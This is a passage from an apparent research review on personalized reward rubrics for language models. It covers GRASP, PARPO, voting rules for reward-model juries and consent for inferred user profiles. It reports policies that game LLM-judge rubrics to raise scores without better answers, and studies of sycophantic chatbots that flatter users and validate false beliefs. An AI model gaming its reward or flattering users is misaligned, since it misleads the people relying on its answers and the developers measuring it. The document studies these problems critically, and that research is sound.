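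A teacher that has the criteria may still ignore some of them. Before training, GRASP has the teacher answer each question, has an LLM judge score the answers, and keeps only the questions on which the teacher fully meets every criterion. This filtering improved the results for all four models that Qiu and colleagues tested, but it doesn't check whether the criteria are right for the user.

The table shows how well the answers covered users' criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner is Salemi and Zamani's method of predicting the criteria before answering. "One score per answer" is a reinforcement learning method that uses the criteria as an overall reward.

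| Model | Earlier posts, no training | Planner | One score per answer | GRASP | GRASP with shuffled criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.405 | 0.461 | 0.398 | 0.526 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.536 | 0.425 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.450 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.518 | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 0.516 |

GRASP had the best average with every model, but its lead over the strongest alternative ranged from 0.064 with Gemma2-9B to 0.004 with Qwen3-4B. Using a larger model as the teacher did not clearly help.

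In the last column, the teacher received criteria from other questions, and the students did no better than with no training. The gains therefore depend on what the criteria contain. The test doesn't show that the student learned about individual users, because criteria from someone else's question usually fit neither the user nor the current question. Giving the teacher criteria from another user who had asked a similar question would show whether the student learned about the user or only about the kind of question. Each LaMP-QA user contributes only one question, so the student may mostly have learned what people who ask that kind of question want.

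GRASP trains one model for everybody, so it needs few resources per user. But training absorbs the criteria into the model's weights, leaving users no written criteria to correct. An LLM judge scores each answer on whether it covers the user's criteria, with no separate check for false statements.

### A sum or a gate

A reward that includes a general floor can treat it as one part of a weighted sum or as a gate that an answer must pass first:

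sum: reward = w × floor + (1 − w) × personal score

gate: reward = personal score if the floor score reaches a threshold, otherwise 0

Suppose a father believes the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory and asks for a fun explanation for his daughter. The personal score measures charm and brevity, and the floor measures accuracy. The table uses equal weights for the sum and a threshold of 0.8 for the gate.

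| Answer | Accuracy | Personal score | Sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dry | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Charming but false | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correct, with a joke | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.55 |

The false answer wins under the sum because its charm makes up for the error. The gate gives it a reward of zero, and the personal score decides between the two correct answers. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.6 would fix this case, but an equally charming answer with an accuracy of 0.7 would then beat the joke 0.82 to 0.76. P-GenRM's weighted rubrics have the same weakness.

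Personal criteria can also conflict with the floor. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on sycophancy, includes a grading rubric under which the best responses go along with the user's perspective and don't challenge the user's claims. That criterion would favour the false answer to the father's question.

If every answer the policy writes fails the accuracy gate, they all get zero, and the reward doesn't show which came closest to passing. The gate also doesn't reward further gains in accuracy above the threshold. One compromise is to reward accuracy below the threshold and add the personal score only above it.

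Most importantly, a gate's reliability depends on its judge's accuracy. If eight of 16 answers are false and the judge independently passes each false one with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets through. A false answer that gets through wins if it is the most pleasing one left.

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router designed to minimize cost while keeping each user's satisfaction above a required level. In an experiment with three users, both learning each user's preferences separately and pooling them met this requirement, but learning them separately cost less.

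### How PARPO balances correctness and preference

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, developed PARPO to train AI agents whose best course of action depends on the user. Their example is a day trip to Tokyo, for which one person might want museums and another anime. PARPO gives each attempt a general reward for completing the task properly and a personal reward for suiting the user. It converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the attempt is than expected, and adds the two:

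general advantage = (general reward − group average) / group spread

personal advantage = (personal reward − user's baseline) / user's spread

total = w₁ × general advantage + w₂ × personal advantage

The group consists of several attempts at the same task. The user's spread is the standard deviation of their past personal rewards. Dividing by the spread prevents a user whose rewards range from 0.1 to 0.9 from having far more influence on training than one whose rewards range from 0.7 to 0.8.

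The baseline is the group's average personal reward, but it can't fall too far below the user's running average, which the paper calls an anchor. Suppose a user's rewards usually average 0.8 with a spread of 0.1, and the baseline can be at most one spread lower. If three new attempts score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the baseline is 0.7. The best attempt then gets a personal advantage of −3, whereas a baseline equal to the group's average would have given it a positive advantage despite its low score. The formula sets a lower limit on the baseline, although Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the rule as stopping the baseline from drifting too far above the user's average.

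PARPO keeps the two rewards on comparable scales but still adds them, so it sets no minimum for the general reward. With weights of 0.5 each, an attempt with a general advantage of −1 and a personal advantage of +1.5 gets a total of +0.25, and training makes it more likely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants. LLM judges rate how personalized and how proactive the agent is, and how well it carries out the procedure. The overall score is the average of the three ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

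| Version | Personalization (out of 5) | Procedure (out of 5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.23 | 3.84 | 0.771 |
| Without the general reward | 3.77 | 3.67 | 0.720 |
| Without the personal reward | 3.75 | 3.73 | 0.721 |
| Without the user's anchor | 3.90 | 3.60 | 0.725 |
| Standard training (GRPO) in place of PARPO | 3.93 | 3.55 | 0.723 |
| Without the learned preference model | 4.00 | 3.88 | 0.760 |

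Separating the rewards without the anchor barely improved on standard training, so most of PARPO's advantage seems to come from the anchor. Removing the general reward lowered personalization about as much as removing the personal reward did. The two rewards may therefore overlap heavily, which would mean the benchmark has few tasks where correctness and preference conflict.

Some of these differences may be noise. The learned preference model has one part for a user's own interests and another for the influence of popularity. Removing either part lowered the overall score by 0.05 to 0.06, but removing the whole model lowered it by only 0.01.

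The full method beat the strongest competing method by 0.03 with this model and by 0.05 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On a second benchmark, about advice to online merchants, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.896 for matching the merchant's profile, compared with 2.894 for the best competing training method and 3.886 for GPT-4o without this training. In a small blind test on 20 ETAPP tasks, 15 human experts judging on behalf of the benchmark's users rated PARPO's answers above those of three other systems, with the largest lead on relevance to the user.

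### How policies exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied policies that raise their rubric scores without giving better answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using criteria written for each question. One LLM judge provided the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions.

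With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely addressed the same broad topic.

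Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel compared the original model with one given medical training using this judge. It preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

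The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6% of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The first change adds about 13 points out of 100 to the rubric score, while the second subtracts about 0.2. Listing the facts that a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

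Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this explanation is based on correlations. They didn't change the balance of criteria to see whether the effect disappeared, and they ran each training setup only once. They also used language models to judge quality.

### When the system has guessed the criteria

These experiments used general rubrics, whose criteria depend on the question and are the same for every user. They did not test inferred personal rubrics, but there are good reasons to expect similar problems with them.

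Suppose a personal rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Seven reward things the user wants, but the other three reward things she dislikes, such as gardening metaphors. Before training, the average answer meets 3.5 of the right criteria and 1.5 of the wrong ones, so it scores 5 out of 10. Training may raise the second number more, because adding a metaphor is easier than pitching an explanation at exactly her level. If the averages rise to 4 right criteria and 3 wrong ones, the score rises to 7. But if every criterion matters equally to her, the answers have become worse, because wanted features now outnumber unwanted ones by 1 instead of 2.

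Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect without any training, because the highest score often goes to an answer that the rubric overrates. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is error. The score overstates the improvement by about 0.4 standard deviations with two answers and 1.25 with 16. In this simple model, the chosen answer is still better than average, but the score becomes less reliable as the system compares more answers.

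Inferred rubrics may be especially easy to exploit because some LLM judges reward visible signs of personalization that hardly affect human ratings, as Zhang and colleagues found in their study of personalized answers. A criterion such as "connects the answer to the user's interests" rewards the presence of certain content, so a policy could satisfy it by naming a hobby.

Wrong guesses can also leave people worse off than no personalization. An appendix to *From Correctness to Preference* proves that choosing separately for each user is never worse than choosing once for everybody, but the proof assumes that the system knows each user's true preferences. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a system that knew each user's preference would satisfy everyone. A system that guessed with 55% accuracy would satisfy fewer people than one that always wrote short answers.

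Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measure how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt, much as GRASP does for its training loss. In all four main training runs, this gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But a policy can learn to write as if it had the rubric even when the rubric describes the wrong person. The developer has to show the new answers to the user to detect that.

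## Whose preferences the personal rubric represents

Other people and models shape a user's personal rubric before the user sees an answer written to it. Developers write the general list of criteria, which may then be shortened using a survey. One language model writes the persona, and another simulates the user. An unusual preference can be lost at any of these steps, and the user may never find out.

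### How a minority taste disappears

Whoever writes the general rubric decides which qualities the system can reward. Suppose it includes "presents information clearly, using tables and headings" but has no criterion that rewards plain running text. A blind user who listens to answers through a screen reader may find tables tiresome. If weights can't be negative, this user's personal rubric can ignore the criterion but can't penalize tables or reward plain text.

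A survey can then remove criteria that most people don't need. ProPerSim, for example, dropped the two that fewer than half of its respondents considered necessary. Each dropped criterion matters only to a minority, but most people may belong to at least one of these minorities. Suppose a list includes ten criteria that are each needed by 15% of people, independently of the others. A majority vote removes all ten, and about 80% of people (1 − 0.85¹⁰) lose at least one criterion they need.

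Majority votes also hide disagreement in training data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that applies voting theory to AI training. It reports that many prominent projects replace split judgements with the majority's verdict before training a reward model. A 60/40 split then enters the data as 100/0, and the reward model can't learn from it that 40% disagreed.

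The model that writes the persona has to compress a user's record into a few sentences, which favours frequent preferences. If eight of a user's ten choices favour clear structure and two favour jokes, "values clear, well-organized answers" is a fair summary, but it leaves out the jokes, which may be what sets this user apart. SynthesizeMe's personas mentioned humour far less often than analytical depth, though those users may have wanted depth more often.

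The model that plays the user fills the remaining gaps with its own habits, including agreement. When people ask for personal advice, AI models endorse their actions 49% more often than human respondents do (Cheng et al., 2026). If a user likes an assistant to argue with her but her persona doesn't mention it, the model may choose the agreeable answer on her behalf, and her rubric will then reward agreement. This effect on the rubric is a conjecture, because Cheng et al. measured the advice models give, not the choices they make while playing someone else.

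If each of the four steps independently kept an unusual taste 80% of the time, only 41% of such tastes would reach the finished rubric. People with common tastes would lose much less, because the default guess is usually right about them.

### What people pick and what they endorse

A rubric without any of these distortions could still misrepresent the user, because it would describe their momentary preferences, meaning what they picked on the spot. These can differ from their reflective preferences, which they would stand by after thinking it over. For example, someone may enjoy an answer that takes their side in a quarrel but wish a week later that it hadn't.

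The Korean blog article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee doesn't report the size of these differences.

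Hall and Hart's participants each used only one chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected from chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that their chosen system gave the most useful advice.

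These results partly support personal rewards, since 45.4% of participants chose a different system and a pooled reward would override their preference. But they also show a danger, because a personal reward learned from someone in the majority would favour flattery, without other users' dissenting choices to offset this.

Users may not notice the flattery. In experiments by Cheng et al., people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model. Participants also rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, according to Stanford University's account of the research (2026). A user who asks for objectivity could therefore rate a flattering answer highly on that criterion.

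OpenAI had this problem with feedback pooled from many users. According to Lee, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI concluded that this weakened an older reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

The main tests in SynthesizeMe, P-Check and P-GenRM measure how accurately a personal reward model predicts which answer a person preferred at the time. A model with perfect accuracy on these tests could still train an assistant that its user would reject on reflection, because people don't always endorse what they pick.

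But the evidence for such a gap is indirect. Feeling that a conversation was instructive is different from endorsing it later, and wanting comfort on a bad day isn't a mistake. Lee also notes that Hall and Hart studied a single conversation about one kind of problem and didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

### The case for personal standards

The main argument for personalization is that people disagree, so a single standard has to override someone's preferences. Freedman summarizes three responses to disagreement that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Overton pluralism aims to cover the range of reasonable views. Distributional pluralism reproduces the population's mix of preferences. Steerable pluralism lets a user or operator adjust the values that the system expresses.

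Suppose a parent asks whether a ten-year-old should have a smartphone. An Overton system would set out the main positions, and a distributional system would take each position about as often as people do. A steerable system could answer from the parent's own values. Personal rubrics belong to this third kind, though a rubric could also include a request for the full range of views.

Averaging can even override a majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled reward models rank answers by Borda count, which can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. For example, 55% of users might rank a witty answer first, a plain one second and a weak one last, while the other 45% rank the plain answer first, the weak one second and the witty one last. The witty answer beats each alternative 55% of the time. The plain answer beats the witty one 45% of the time and the weak one every time, an average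 of 72.5%, so it gets the highest reward although most users prefer the witty one.

### Narrower choices, profiles and other people

A personal standard can also narrow what a person sees. *The Basic B*** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Facebook records of 1,000 American users, which contained about 110,000 real choices. GPT-4o made 50 choices for each user, each between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user. A personalized agent received their age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

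The table shows how the agents' selections differed from the baseline, in standard deviations. Distinctiveness is higher when the chosen pages are less popular.

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety in the psychological profiles of the pages' followers | +0.12 | −0.09 |

The personalized agent kept people more distinct from one another but reduced the variety within each person's choices. This can happen when an agent always picks the likeliest option. If someone reads crime novels 60% of the time and poetry 40%, the agent will pick crime every time. Pooled rewards have the same effect on a population split 60/40, except that the majority and minority tastes then belong to different people.

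In a second study, 348 people filled a watchlist, shopping basket or playlist from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. The personalized agent again reduced topic variety more than the generic agent did, by 0.43 standard deviations relative to random selection compared with 0.12. But it picked more distinctive items than the participants did, by 0.74 standard deviations. In the first study it had made choices less distinctive, so the claim that the second study replicates the first is only partly true.

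The effects in the first study are small. In both comparisons, the agents selected items on one occasion, and no one was exposed to their selections over months. The results therefore show that a personalized agent can make narrower choices, but not that its user's tastes become narrower.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments, one with 1,183 participants, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* distinguishes agreement sycophancy, where a model agrees too readily, from perspective sycophancy, where it mirrors the user's views. A personal rubric could explicitly reward perspective sycophancy with a criterion such as "shares the user's political outlook".

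Personal rubrics also raise privacy problems. One sample prompt in Matz and colleagues' paper, based on a real participant, describes a 27-year-old woman who follows a page on breastfeeding, often mentions her spouse and children, and is stressed at work. GPT-4o inferred the details about her family and work from her status updates. A rubric built from this record might include "suggests activities that fit around a baby". Plain wording helps her find and correct mistakes, but it lets anyone else who obtains the rubric read about her life.

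A flattering assistant can also harm people other than the user. Stanford University reports that participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less likely to apologize or make amends. A rubric built only from the user's preferences gives no weight to the interests of the person owed an apology.

### The general floor and its authors

Supporters of personalization can reply that a general floor would limit these harms, for instance by forbidding answers that encourage a delusion. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) warns that warmer chatbots are more likely to validate false beliefs, particularly when users disclose that they are vulnerable, which is a reason to include accuracy in the floor.

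Shared rules can change how a model behaves, at least in simulation. Lee describes a test by de la Rosa and Madisetti with eight models, 16 scenarios drawn from clinical practice and 1,280 simulated conversations. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced delusion-affirming answers by 73.8%. Having the model also check its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. The researchers didn't test the rule on real people.

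A floor that checks one answer at a time can't detect narrowing. An agent's recommendation of a fortieth crime novel in a row may be accurate and safe, so it passes. To see the pattern, a developer would have to measure variety over weeks of recommendations. One-sided advice can also pass if every supportive sentence in it is true.

The people who write the floor also have more power over minorities than the people who write an ordinary list, because no personal weight can override the floor. People can disagree about what counts as accurate, and even more about what counts as "safe" or "respectful". A ban on frank discussion of drugs might protect some users and deny others advice that would make drug use less dangerous. Each rule in the floor removes a choice from everyone, which is a reason to keep the floor short and give more people a say in it.

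Even a floor that suits most people today may not suit them later. Freedman imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, an early meeting on AI, had built a working system, given it the values of their time and deployed it widely. People today would find those values repressive, and the system's continued use would hold back moral change. Freedman calls this danger value lock-in.

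### Juries of personal reward models

Freedman's proposal, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, uses a jury of personal reward models, each defined by one person's LoRe weights. The system generates several different answers, each model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Because the vote selects one answer for everybody, the method suits shared rules better than questions of personal taste.

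For example, a jury of 100 might rank three ways to answer a question about a recreational drug:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Refuse | General warnings | Full safety advice |
| 40 | Full safety advice | General warnings | Refuse |
| 15 | General warnings | Full safety advice | Refuse |

If only first choices count, refusal wins with 45 votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, the general warnings, and passes its 15 votes to full safety advice, which then beats refusal by 55 to 45. Copeland's method compares two answers at a time and picks the general warnings, which beat refusal by 55 to 45 and full advice by 60 to 40. A Borda count also picks the general warnings.

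Which of the three possible winners is chosen depends on the voting rule. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and under a rule that counts only first choices, these versions can split the votes of jurors who agree. Pooled training also applies a voting rule, the Borda count, though usually nobody chose it. With a jury, people can inspect the rule and argue for another one.

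To keep the jury current, developers ask new participants a small selection of the original questions, fit weights for each participant, and add these participants to later juries. The basic rewards stay the same, which keeps the cost low but limits which new values the jurors can express.

Freedman's demonstration uses simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with different weights on moral concerns such as care, equality and purity. It can show how the voting and updating work, but not whether jurors fitted to real people would vote as those people do. If the jurors were models built from inaccurate personas, the errors in those personas would affect the vote.

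### Choosing whom to ask

Asking people directly would correct some of these errors, but developers can collect only a limited number of human answers. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to decide which people to ask and which to simulate. They measure how well the training data represent a person by subtracting the simulator's average squared error for that person from 1. If the simulator gives every answer a 50% chance of being preferred, its error is 0.25 and the person's score is 0.75.

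The method then ranks possible questions by approximate priority:

priority = expected error removed × person's fixed weight × (person's score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The number ρ controls how much extra attention poorly represented people get. At ρ = 1, one of the two main settings in the experiments, they get none. At the other, ρ = −5, a question for someone with a score of 0.75 gets about 2.4 times the priority of an equally useful question for someone with a score of 0.95. The ρ = −5 setting also gives members of a designated group twice the fixed weight of everyone else. The system picks the question with the highest priority, updates the score of the person it was for, and repeats until the budget runs out.

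Ding and colleagues compared policies trained entirely on simulated labels with policies trained entirely on true ones. Policies trained with true labels for 20% of the comparisons, chosen by this method, closed 75–86% of the gap between the two in how well they predicted preferences. Those preferences were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work with real people's answers.

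Ding and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing welfare, but they measure welfare by how accurately the data represent each person, without counting how much that person stands to lose. In the college-admissions example, low-income students lose more from a poor answer than others, and a developer would have to account for that by giving them a higher fixed weight. In the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 10% of the personas to the designated group, so they didn't have to decide who deserves priority.

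Before it asks anyone questions, the method also estimates who is poorly represented by comparing the simulator's predictions with those of other language models. Suppose the simulator gives a 90% chance that a user prefers the agreeable answer, and the other models also average 90%. The estimated error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, but if the user prefers the challenging answer, the true error is 0.81. Someone whom all the models misjudge in the same way therefore appears well represented and gets low priority for questions. Such shared errors are plausible, since the models in Zhang, Liu and August's study agreed with one another more than with people. Reserving some questions for people chosen at random would reveal some of these errors.

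### Reflective dialogue

Even when asked directly, a user may state only a momentary preference. Blair and colleagues (2025), whose work Ding and colleagues cite, use a reflective dialogue to build a reward model for each person. In such a dialogue, the assistant could ask a user why he chose an answer that took his side. If he says he values loyalty, it could show him an equally loyal answer that encourages him to end a friendship over a misunderstanding. He might then revise his criterion to "supports me, but tells me when I may be wrong".

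However, the assistant's questions may move him towards the model's views instead of clarifying his own. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes judging AI influence against deliberative polling, in which people answer questions, study balanced information, discuss the subject and answer again. A developer could test rubrics similarly by checking whether dialogue with an assistant changes people's criteria the way discussion with other people does. Cosmos Institute also warns against rewarding a model for leaving views unchanged, since the model might then stop people from changing their minds when they want to.

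### Consent, inspection and correction

Consent to a personal rubric would have to cover what the system infers as well as the data it stores. Someone who lets an assistant keep old conversations hasn't necessarily agreed to be psychologically profiled. Participants in PRISM-X found it more acceptable for a system to ask for their preferences than to infer them. Users would also need to know whether the system uses their record to serve other people, as P-GenRM does when it borrows judgements from similar users. If they withdraw consent, deleting the persona and rubric is easy, but removing their influence from a shared model already trained on their record is much harder.

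To inspect a rubric, the user needs to see its criteria, weights and score levels, and the evidence for each criterion. "Prefers gentle criticism, inferred from two choices" is easier to challenge than "prefers gentle criticism". The rubric should also mark which criteria the user stated, which the system inferred and which belong to the general floor. An LLM judge may interpret a criterion in an unexpected way, so the user should be able to see how the judge scores a few real answers.

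A user's correction to the rubric has to override the conversations the rubric was inferred from. Otherwise, if a user deletes "likes gardening analogies", the system may infer it again from the same conversations. If the rubric is in the prompt, the correction can take effect in the next answer. If the developer has trained a model on the rubric, the deleted preference may persist in the weights, so the developer has to test the model's answers and perhaps retrain it.

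Users who can edit their rubric can also delete the line that makes an assistant challenge them. Lee argues that companies should let users choose how much a chatbot challenges them, but make restrained agreement the default in counselling and conversations about decisions. Lee supports this with a Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449 people, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.
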